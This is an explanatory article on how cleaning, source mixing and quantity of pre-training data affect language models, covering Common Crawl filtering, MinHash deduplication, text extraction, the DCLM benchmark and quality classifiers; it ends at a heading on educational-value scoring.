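# How cleaning, source balance and quantity of pre-training data affect what a language model can do

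## What is a training corpus, and how is its effect on a model measured?

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as one. The first and longest stage of building these systems is pre-training, in which the model predicts what comes next at every point in a very large corpus. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but most of its command of language, facts and code comes from pre-training. Developers have to decide which text to remove from the corpus, in what proportions to mix the remaining sources, and how much text to use. Because of these decisions, two models of identical design can differ greatly in ability.

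### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common way to make them is byte-pair encoding: start from single characters or bytes and keep merging the pairs that turn up together most often. A frequent word ends up as one token and a rare one as several. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a text x as a product over its tokens s₁, s₂ and so on:

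p(x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to a token given all the tokens before it. Pre-training raises these probabilities for real text.

Training reduces a model's prediction error by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion and its successor GPT-3 has 175 billion. The measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 on that token, one half gives 0.69, and a perfect prediction gives 0. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4.

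Each training token takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how every parameter should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Scaling laws are used to find the best balance between model size and tokens, and a classic answer is about 20 tokens per parameter.

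### Where the text comes from

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2007 and distributes the copies for free. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the archive yielded around 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, most of which was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish rather than natural language. The rest of the training text comes from cleaner but much smaller sources, such as books, encyclopedias, scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and question-and-answer sites.

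Training corpora have differed largely in how their builders dealt with low-quality text. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues found the quality of Common Crawl poor, so they instead collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma" (net approval from other users). This gave them 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. The corpus C4, also from 2019, contains about 750 gigabytes of text, selected from a single month of Common Crawl using hand-written rules. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, cut 45 terabytes of compressed crawl text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled trusted sources. They then added a larger set of Reddit-linked pages, two collections of books, and Wikipedia, and deliberately did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. Wikipedia held about 0.6% of the available tokens but made up 3%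 of the training mix, so the model saw it 3.4 times during training but saw less than half of the crawl.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) carried that idea furthest in *The Pile*, which combined 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Common Crawl supplied only 18% of the final mix. Biomedical papers made up 14%, a book collection 12%, papers from the preprint server arXiv 9%, code from GitHub 8%, court opinions 6%, Wikipedia 1.5% and emails from the energy company Enron 0.14%. Carefully assembled collections like this can supply only a limited amount of text, though. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that compute-optimal training of a model of GPT-3's size would need about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times what the largest public English corpora then held. They went back to using the web alone and extracted five trillion tokens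 from it.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and how a test gets its score

Loss on unseen text measures how well a model predicts that text, but people mostly want to know what the model can do, so researchers also test it on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. In few-shot testing, the prompt adds some worked examples (Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100). The model's parameters do not change in either case.

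OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, used "zero-shot" to mean that the model had no training on the task's own data. Brown and colleagues found this ambiguous, because such tests often put demonstrations in the prompt, so they defined "zero-shot" and "few-shot" by the number of demonstrations. People still use the older, looser meaning, and much of the evidence they quote as "zero-shot" is few-shot, or is a loss in bits per byte rather than a task score. MMLU, a popular test of 14,042 four-option questions across 57 subjects, is usually 5-shot.

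The number of examples in the prompt can change a model's score substantially. GPT-3 answered 14.4% of the WebQuestions set correctly with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. Examples hardly mattered on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, and the three scores were 78.9%, 78.1% and 79.3%. Comparing two corpora is safe as long as both models are given the same prompt, but comparisons across papers are often unreliable because the prompts may differ.

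Even a multiple-choice test can be scored in more than one way. Usually, the option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Some test software compares the probabilities of the full answers, and some compares only those of the letters A to D. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) ran MMLU both ways. With letters, every model of about a billion parameters scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing. With full answers, these small models scored above chance, but three good models of 7 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 43% and 44%, whereas their scores with letters had ranged from 56% to 62%. A small model's low score on MMLU may therefore be due as much to the answer format as to a lack of knowledge.

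Chance also spoils averages. A score of 60% is poor on a yes-or-no test and respectable on one with four options. Li and colleagues correct for this with centred accuracy, which rescales each task so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that scores 40% on a four-option test and 60% on a two-option test has the same centred accuracy on both, because (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 and (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 both equal 0.20. The raw scores are 20 points apart, but on each test the model has covered a fifth of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. Papers usually multiply centred accuracy by 100. A three-point gain on that scale is a gain of less than three points in raw accuracy wherever chance is above zero.

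Bits per byte solves a different problem, that loss per token depends on how the text was cut up. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 40-byte sentence into 10 tokens and a model's loss is 2.8 on each, while another splits it into 8 tokens and a second model's loss is 3.5. The second model looks worse, but both have a total loss of 28 on the same sentence. Gao and colleagues therefore divide by length in bytes and convert to base 2:

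bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss / ln 2

Both models score 1.01. The measure is especially useful for small models, because it changes smoothly even while accuracy is still at chance. Researchers sometimes apply it only to the correct answer of a benchmark question. A lower figure on one source than on another doesn't prove that the model handles that source better, because some text is more predictable.

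### Holding everything else still

To measure how a corpus affects a model, a researcher has to change the corpus while keeping the architecture, parameter count, number of training tokens and training recipe the same. The recipe's effect is easy to underestimate. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same filtered text, changing only the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and a related setting called weight decay. These changes raised its MMLU score from 29.2% to 38.3%. If two teams had published those runs with different corpora, readers would have wrongly attributed the nine-point gain to the data.

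DataComp-LM (DCLM) is the best-developed benchmark of this kind. It starts from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion Common Crawl documents, all from before 2023. The pool excludes later crawls to limit the amount of machine-written text. A participant picks one of five scales, selects a training set from that scale's share of the pool, trains a model with standard code and fixed settings, and tests it on 53 tasks. A second track also allows data from outside the pool.

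| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 15.7 trillion |

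"1x" means 20 tokens per parameter and "2x" means 40. The pool is always about 57 times as large as the training set, so that a participant can't win at a small scale by keeping less than a thousandth of the largest pool. A filter that strict would leave too little data to train a large model.

DCLM reports three main scores: 5-shot MMLU accuracy, centred accuracy over all 53 tasks, and CORE, which is centred accuracy over 22 tasks that give a steady signal even for small models. Only 7 of those 22 tasks are zero-shot, and most of the others put ten examples in the prompt, but Penedo and colleagues tested RefinedWeb on 18 tasks, all zero-shot. Much of what is known about text extraction and quality classifiers comes from the 416 baseline experiments that Li and colleagues ran in the DCLM framework.

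### Do small runs predict large ones?

The smallest DCLM training run would take 26 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and the largest would take 7,300 hours. Training a full-size model on each of hundreds of corpora is impractical, so the approach depends on corpora ranking in the same order whether they are used to train small models or large ones.

In DCLM, results from small models mostly predict results from larger ones. Li and colleagues took ten ways of building a training set and compared the scores at each smaller scale with those at 7B-1x. The correlation was 0.838 from the 400M scale, 0.956 from 1B and 0.982 from 3B. They call this rank correlation, but the statistic is Pearson's r, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, not how often the rank order changes. The correlation is highest at 3B partly as the scales are closest there, since the 3B runs use about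 a sixth of the compute of the 7B-1x runs, while the 400M runs use less than a two-hundredth. A 400M model is therefore more useful for ruling out bad training sets than for choosing between two decent ones.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also found that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models alike, even across a 175-fold gap in compute, but in some settings a much smaller model's results did not track the large one's. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 corpora, more than DCLM did, at 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Small runs predicted the better corpus with little compute for MMLU and for the school science questions of ARC, needed more compute for HellaSwag, and predicted poorly at every size for SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. The MMLU result presumably depends on a smoother score than whether the model picks the right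 letter, since billion-parameter models cannot beat chance at picking letters.

A more awkward objection concerns the fixed recipe itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a DCLM corpus and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. At one ordinary learning rate the original won, both on loss and on the average of five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate the stricter version won on both. Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on the test text by roughly

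−η (g_test · g_train) + ½ η² (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here g_train and g_test are the gradients, the directions of steepest increase in loss on the training and test text, and H describes how the test loss curves. The first term favors training text that changes the model in the same direction as the test text would. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate η, and at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking of two corpora.

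Wang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of corpora should tune the training settings for each one, since companies train their large models that way. Tuning every small run would cost too much, so they propose training the small models at a very low learning rate, at most one-thirtieth of the usual rate. Across 23 corpora, this raised the correlation between the corpus rankings from a 125-million-parameter model and those from a tuned 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95.

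Li and colleagues had checked for this problem by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on three corpora under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The order of the corpora on CORE was the same every time. This is compatible with the finding of Wang and colleagues, who compared closely related corpora, because Li and colleagues' three corpora were far apart, with 6.5 CORE points between worst and best at the default settings. A large gap under a fixed recipe is probably real, but a small one may be due to the learning rate. The size of a gap is also less reliable than its direction. In the 7B runs with two learning rates, filtering the data raised MMLU by 3.8 points under one setting and by 12.8 under the other.

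DCLM also has narrower limits, most of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. They varied one design choice at a time, so combinations remain largely untested. They could not repeat enough runs to estimate how much of a small difference is due to chance. Nearly all the experiments use one tokenizer, and no model has more than 7 billion parameters. The baseline corpus was designed for English language understanding, and models trained on it are weaker at code and mathematics.

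The training runs are also short by commercial standards. DCLM ranks corpora using runs of 20 or 40 tokens per parameter, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, close to 1,900 per parameter. Li and colleagues trained one 7B model on 2.6 trillion tokens, but they used a single data mix, so the result doesn't show whether another corpus would have overtaken it at that length. Rankings could change in longer runs because a filter that keeps only a small fraction of the web can give the best results in a short run but leave too little text for a long one.

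## What does cleaning web text involve, and what does each step gain?

Before a model trains on Common Crawl pages, a series of filters removes most of them. RefinedWeb is a good example because Penedo and colleagues described every step and trained models on the text from three stages of the process. Apart from a language classifier, their pipeline uses only hand-written rules and duplicate removal. They avoided machine-learned quality filters because they worried these might add bias.

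### From web page to clean text

The first check looks only at a page's address, which takes little computation. The pipeline rejects pages from 4.6 million listed domains, nearly all of them pornographic, and then searches the remaining addresses for suspicious words. One unmistakable word is enough to reject a page, but milder words such as "webcam" count only if there are at least two. When Penedo and colleagues ran the domain list on 832 million pages, it matched 0.73% of them. The most frequent matches included harmless blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, which they then took off the list. Unlike C4's filter, theirs didn't search the text itself for banned words, because that throws out medical and legal pages. They also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and similar sites so that other developers could add those sources separately.

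The next step is text extraction. A page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, which mixes the main text with menus, adverts and footers. Common Crawl also supplies plain-text versions, called WET files, but these keep much of the clutter. Penedo and colleagues therefore started from the HTML and used trafilatura, an open-source program designed to keep only the main content.

A small classifier then identifies each page's language from short runs of characters, giving a score for each of 176 languages. The pipeline drops any page whose best score is below 0.65, which usually means that the page has no natural text. For RefinedWeb, it keeps only English pages. At this point 48% of the original pages remain, and most of the losses are due to language.

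Heuristic filters come next, many borrowed from the training corpus of Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind. They remove pages that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or phrases, and pages with an abnormal length or too many symbols per word, which are often machine-made spam. Other rules delete individual lines that are mostly capitals, contain only numbers or a single word, or are counters such as "3 likes", and trim phrases like "sign-in" and "Read more..." from short lines. If the flagged lines hold more than 5% of a page's words, the filters remove the whole page. After these steps, 23% of the crawl remains.

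Removing duplicates halves the text again, to about 12%. These last two shares are approximate because Penedo and colleagues counted pages up to the language check and tokens after it.

### How to find near-copies

The web contains many duplicate pages. The largest groups of duplicates in RefinedWeb's source text each had hundreds of thousands of pages, such as cookie notices, requests to turn on JavaScript and offers to sell a domain name. Comparing every pair among billions of pages is impractical, so most pipelines find duplicates with MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997.

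MinHash treats a page as a set of overlapping five-word sequences, or 5-grams. The similarity of pages A and B is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A hash function turns each 5-gram into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number if the 5-gram with the lowest number across both pages appears in each of them. Every 5-gram is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the chance of a match equals J, the share of the two pages' distinct 5-grams that appear in both. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each page a short signature, and the share of matching entries in two signatures estimates J.

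Comparing all the signatures would still take too long, so the program divides each one into b buckets of r hashes. It treats two pages as duplicates if all r hashes match in at least one bucket. For pages of similarity s, a given bucket matches with probability sʳ, and all b buckets fail to match with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. Therefore:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 buckets of 8 hashes to detect near-duplicate pages when building FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Two pages with a similarity of 0.75 match on all 8 hashes in a given bucket with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. They match in none of the 14 buckets with probability 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the program detects the pair 77% of the time.

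The main text of the RefinedWeb paper gives its setting as 20 buckets of 450 hashes, which can't be right. With those numbers, even pages with a similarity of 0.99 would match only a fifth of the time. The appendix has it the other way round, with 450 buckets of 20. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Similarity | FineWeb: 14 buckets of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
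| 0.50 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | over 99% |

RefinedWeb's cutoff is much sharper, but it needs 9,000 hashes per page, compared with 112 for FineWeb. Both pipelines then link the matches into clusters and keep one page from each at random. If page A matches page B and page B matches page C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C are less alike.

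MinHash misses passages that appear in many otherwise different pages. To find them, the RefinedWeb pipeline joins all the documents into one long text and sorts every position in it by the words that follow. This sorted list, called a suffix array, puts identical passages next to each other. The pipeline then deletes every repeated passage of more than 50 tokens, including the first copy, which sometimes cuts a page off in the middle of a sentence.

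### What the rules and deduplication gain

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on RefinedWeb's text at three stages of cleaning, and tested them zero-shot on six tasks. The "raw" text had already gone through the address check, trafilatura and the language classifier.

| Training text | 1B model, 27B tokens | 3B model, 60B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 52.7% | 57.4% |
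| After the rules | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| After the rules and deduplication | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Cleaning the small model's text added 3.5 points to its average score. Guessing would score 37.5% on average, so cleaning raised the model's margin over chance by nearly a quarter. Moving from the small model to the larger one on raw text added 4.7 points but took several times the compute. Deduplication improved scores more than the rules did at both model sizes.

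They also applied both stages to other corpora, including two releases of OSCAR, another collection of Common Crawl text. The scores below are for 1-billion-parameter models, with the share of text removed in brackets.

| Corpus | Unchanged | Rules only | Deduplication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 55.7% | 56.2% (16%) | 55.9% (8%) | 56.4% (18%) |
| OSCAR 2021 | 55.0% | 55.4% (25%) | 55.6% (11%) | 55.5% (28%) |
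| OSCAR 2022 | 52.7% | 52.3% (40%) | 55.6% (61%) | 55.4% (62%) |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 54.2% (27%) | 54.5% (45%) | 55.2% (66%) |

The rules removed 40% of OSCAR 2022 and made the model slightly worse. Before applying them to The Pile, Penedo and colleagues had to adjust the rules for line length and unusual characters, which would otherwise have deleted books and code. Deduplication raised scores every time, by 2.9 points for OSCAR 2022, whose publishers had not removed duplicates, but by only 0.2 for C4, whose builders had already removed repeated three-sentence passages. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to trust, but the larger gain is firm evidence that deduplication helps a lot when a web corpus is full of duplicates.

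The choice of method seems to matter less. In a smaller trial by Penedo and colleagues, the average score on three tasks was 43.5% without deduplication, 46.6% with MinHash, 47.2% with the removal of exact passages, and 47.1% with both. Adding MinHash to exact-passage removal didn't raise the score, but running it first shrank the corpus by nearly 40% before the step that takes more computation. Deleting every page that was more than a fifth duplicate text scored slightly higher, at 48.0%, but would have left less than the five trillion tokens they wanted.

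Another way to find duplicates is a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which passages the program has already seen, with a small chance of wrongly marking a new passage as seen. In DCLM, Li and colleagues found that using a Bloom filter gave a CORE score within 0.2 points of using MinHash combined with a suffix array at the 7B-2x scale. They chose the Bloom filter for their main corpus because it scales better to more than 10 terabytes of text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that MinHash worked better with a Bloom filter than alone.

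*LSHBloom* (2024) compared the accuracy of deduplication methods. DCLM's method and one from the open corpus Dolma caught the most duplicates, but both deleted more pages by mistake than MinHash did, especially when duplicates were rare. Models trained on DCLM were still strong, so some mistaken deletion probably does little harm when text is plentiful.

### Getting more out of the HTML

The corpora in the test above still scored differently after identical rules and deduplication. Penedo and colleagues suspected flaws in the original text extraction, which later filters can't repair. Li and colleagues tested extraction separately, using 1.4-billion-parameter models and RefinedWeb's rules. The CORE score was 20.7 with Common Crawl's WET text, 24.1 with the resiliparse extractor, and 24.5 with trafilatura. FineWeb's builders also got clearly better models from trafilatura than from WET files.

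The gain of more than three points from text extraction helps explain why some finished corpora score higher than others. At the 7B-1x scale, Li and colleagues measured CORE scores of 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama (an open imitation of the training data of Meta's first Llama model) and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb scored highest even though Dolma and RedPajama add curated sources such as Wikipedia. The other three corpora all took their web text from WET files, but they also differ from RefinedWeb in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from extraction.

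Trafilatura and resiliparse scored about the same, so Li and colleagues chose resiliparse, which is eight times faster. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) added a third program, jusText, and again found none that consistently scored best on standard tests. Over three runs, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6 on a version of CORE, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. But the choice of extractor strongly affected which pages survived the rest of the DCLM pipeline. Of the pages that survived with at least one of the three extractors, 61% survived with only one.

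Pooling the pages from all three extractors therefore gave up to 71% more tokens, or 58% more after another round of deduplication. At the 7B-2x scale, the pooled corpus had 662 billion tokens and the model trained on it scored 47.6, compared with 386 billion tokens and 47.4 for resiliparse alone. Lowering the quality threshold for resiliparse raised its total to about 650 billion tokens, but the score was 47.1 and MMLU was more than three points lower than with the pooled corpus. However, MMLU was 52.9% with the original corpus and only 50.8% with the pooled one.

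The choice of extractor matters much more for tables. When a fifth of the training text came from pages with tables, 7-billion-parameter models scored 11.9% on questions about Wikipedia tables if the text was extracted with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, which usually deletes tables. A model can be weak on tables even when its average score on ordinary benchmarks is good. A 7-billion-parameter DCLM model was almost level with Llama 3 8B on the CORE tasks, but it scored 5.0% on the table questions against Llama's 29.3%. Adding pages with tables to the last phase of its training raised its score on those questions above 22%.

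All three of these programs follow hand-written rules. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (*AICC*, 2025) instead used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to label each block of a page as main content or clutter. Running it on 300 billion pages would take too much computation, so they grouped pages that share a template, ran the model on one page from each group and turned its labels into rules for the rest. The model processed only 0.4% of pages. On pages their annotators had marked up, code extracted this way had a similarity of 0.91 to the original, against 0.13 for trafilatura and 0.06 for resiliparse.

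The benefit for training was smaller. With the same later filters and 62 billion training tokens, 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 50.8% on 13 tasks with the new extractor and 49.7% with trafilatura. This one-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs that Li, Gardner and colleagues saw, so it suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one. More faithful extraction also doesn't always help a model more. Resiliparse scored only 0.02 on Ma and colleagues' measure of table structure, and trafilatura 0.34, yet models had learned far more from resiliparse's plain, space-separated tables in the 2026 experiments.

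### When removing duplicates does not help

Deduplication has helped less consistently outside RefinedWeb. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on The Pile and once on a deduplicated copy. They found "no clear benefit" for language modeling. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), an earlier paper on a model trained on The Pile, reported no noticeable effect in small trials and noted that none of the researchers claiming a gain had released models for others to check.

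Part of the explanation may be that many of The Pile's repeats are deliberate, since its builders included their best sources more than once. Penedo and colleagues, who did gain 1.1 points by deduplicating The Pile, suggested that copies of web spam do more harm than copies of curated text. They also removed 45% of the corpus, against about 30% for Pythia. The deduplicated Pile had only 207 billion tokens and the Pythia models trained on 300 billion, so training went through about half of it twice, which reintroduced some repetition. However, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the deduplicated Pythia models memorized less of their training text.

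Common Crawl publishes its archive as a series of snapshots, and many pages appear in several of them. To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots and used MinHash to remove duplicates across all of them, working back from the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. Surprisingly, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of these tokens did little better than one trained without any deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

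To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on 171 billion tokens of the discarded text, after deduplicating it separately. The model trained on the discarded text did better. The remaining text had more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Presumably, good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so keeping only the newest copy of each page leaves an old snapshot with mostly pages that nobody maintained.

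Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's score. Then removing duplicates across snapshots by any of four lighter methods, such as keeping one page per address, made the results worse. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about a hundred can do harm.

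These runs were too short to settle the question. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of the 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies would appear in it less than twice on average, while a model trained on the whole corpus would be trained on all 100. The finding is also about copies across snapshots, whereas "global" deduplication in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) means removing overlap between different sources, such as a web crawl and a separate collection of books.

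Later pipelines use the number of copies of a page to decide how much weight to give it. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, describes removing duplicates across all snapshots and then repeating pages according to how many copies each had. This "rehydration" helped even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which covers a corpus of European Portuguese, describes giving pages from larger clusters of duplicates a higher weight, but only up to a limit, because the very largest clusters tend to be spam or boilerplate.

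### Choosing better rules

Heuristic filters can delete more text than their gains justify. While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested C4's filtering rules because models trained on C4 still scored higher on HellaSwag than models trained on their own data. The rule that drops every line without closing punctuation gave the largest improvement of any single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other C4 rules together gave a larger improvement and removed only about 7%, so the team adopted them and left out the punctuation rule.

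They then looked for new rules with the help of the 2013 snapshot, which they now had in a good version, deduplicated by itself, and a bad one, deduplicated against all the others. They compared more than 50 statistics between the two and picked thresholds where the bad version had more pages. This gave 16 candidate rules, which they tested in training runs of 28 billion tokens. Three did best. They remove pages where:

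- at most 12% of lines end with punctuation,
- at least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point. FineWeb then scored higher than C4 while discarding less text than C4's full set of rules would have.

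## How do classifiers pick out good text, and how much do they gain?

Hand-written rules can reject a page that consists mostly of short lines or repeated phrases, but a fluent advert with ordinary punctuation passes them all. A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page by its wording or meaning, so that developers can keep only the highest-scoring pages. Brown and colleagues filtered GPT-3's web-crawl text this way in 2020, and most of the strongest open corpora since 2024 use such a filter.

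### How to build one

DCLM's classifier is a simple example. Li and colleagues collected 200,000 positive examples, meaning text of the kind they wanted. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions paired with answers, and half from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept only the top-scoring answer to each Reddit question and dropped threads with fewer than three comments. The negative examples were 200,000 random pages from web text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules. Nobody checked that these pages were bad; Li and colleagues assumed only that most of them were worse than the positive examples.

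They then trained fastText, an open-source text classifier, to tell the two sets apart. It learns a list of numbers for every word and every pair of neighbouring words, averages these lists over a document, and turns the average into a probability. With only two classes, this amounts to giving each word or pair a single number u, which is positive if the word is typical of the good examples. If ū is the average of u over a document, the score is:

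p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ū))

Here are three very short documents, with invented values of u:

| Document | Values of u | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer about why the sky is blue | "because" 3, "this means" 4, "light" 1, "the" 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| A holiday diary | "because" 3, "we" −1, "hotel" −2, "the" 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| A shoe shop's page | "free shipping" −5, "buy" −3, "shoes" −2, "the" 0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

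A filter that keeps the top third of this pool keeps only the answer about the sky. It would keep that answer even if the explanation were wrong, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. The cutoff is also relative to the pool, so the diary would rank first among shop pages. DCLM's filter keeps the top 10% of documents. It uses word pairs because they raised CORE by one point over single words in a 7-billion-parameter model.

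### Other ways to score a page

Perplexity filtering needs no negative examples. Li and colleagues trained a reference model with 154 million parameters on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and kept the pages it predicted best. A variant averages the scores the same model gives to its top few candidates for each word, to measure its confidence.

Another method, AskLLM, prompts the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct to judge from the first 1,024 tokens of a page whether the page is suitable for training. The probability of the answer "yes" is the page's score. PageRank rates a website by the links it gets from other sites rather than by its text, and gives more weight to links from highly rated sites. Semantic deduplication removes pages that are similar in meaning, without measuring their quality. It converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning,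 groups similar pages, and deletes all but one page from each set of close neighbours.

The DCLM team compared these methods on the same pool of rule-filtered text, using models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
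| Average of top candidate scores | 29.2 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

The text-based method that needed the least compute performed best. Its gain of 2.7 points over rules alone is probably real, but its one-point lead over the second-best method could be chance. PageRank failed more thoroughly than its single row shows. When Li and colleagues split the pool into five groups by PageRank, every group produced a worse model than a random sample of the whole pool did.

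Repetitive text can score well on perplexity because it is easy to predict. Perplexity is also slow to compute, because a model has to read the entire corpus. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim et al., 2025) replaces the model with a table of how often each token occurs. Normal prose mixes very common words such as "the" with rarer ones in a fairly steady proportion, while a list of product names or a page of symbols does not. The filter computes the mean log frequency of a page's tokens and the standard deviation of their frequencies, and drops pages that are far from the median on these measures. On a corpus of 6 billion tokens, this took a quarter of an hour, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity, and the resulting models had a higher average score across 20 benchmarks. This kind of filter finds broken text, but it can't distinguish a good explanation from a dull but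 grammatical one.

Having a language model judge every page takes even more compute, so most developers have it judge a sample and then train a small model to imitate its judgments. *TBDFiltering* (2026) instead groups pages by their embeddings, estimates the quality of each group, and keeps every page in the good groups.

### The choice of positive examples matters most

Li and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters, changing only the positive examples and keeping fastText and the 10% cutoff fixed. The unfiltered result comes from a separate experiment with the same training settings.

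| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Three of the four classifiers made the model worse on CORE than using no classifier. Those three took their positive examples from sources that developers had traditionally treated as the standard of good text. Adding a classifier therefore does not always help, and the choice of examples may matter more than the algorithm, since scores for the best and worst positive sets differ by 6.3 points. The best set consists mostly of answers to questions, and most benchmark tasks also require answering questions, which may partly explain its higher score.

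Human judgments of page quality were a poor guide to which filter would produce the best training data. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge about 500 random pages, with three votes on each. They measured how often each filter ranked a page that the majority had approved above one it had rejected. AskLLM agreed with the majority most often, at about 82%, but the training set it selected gave a CORE score of only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters both agreed with the majority about 73% of the time, and several fastText filters scored above 31. The sample was small, and the annotators agreed with one another only 71% of the time, but AskLLM should still have scored much higher if human judgment were a good predictor of training value. The annotators judged pages one at a time, whereas a model learns from the whole collection, so a filter that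 matches their judgments need not select the best training set.

### Scoring pages for educational value

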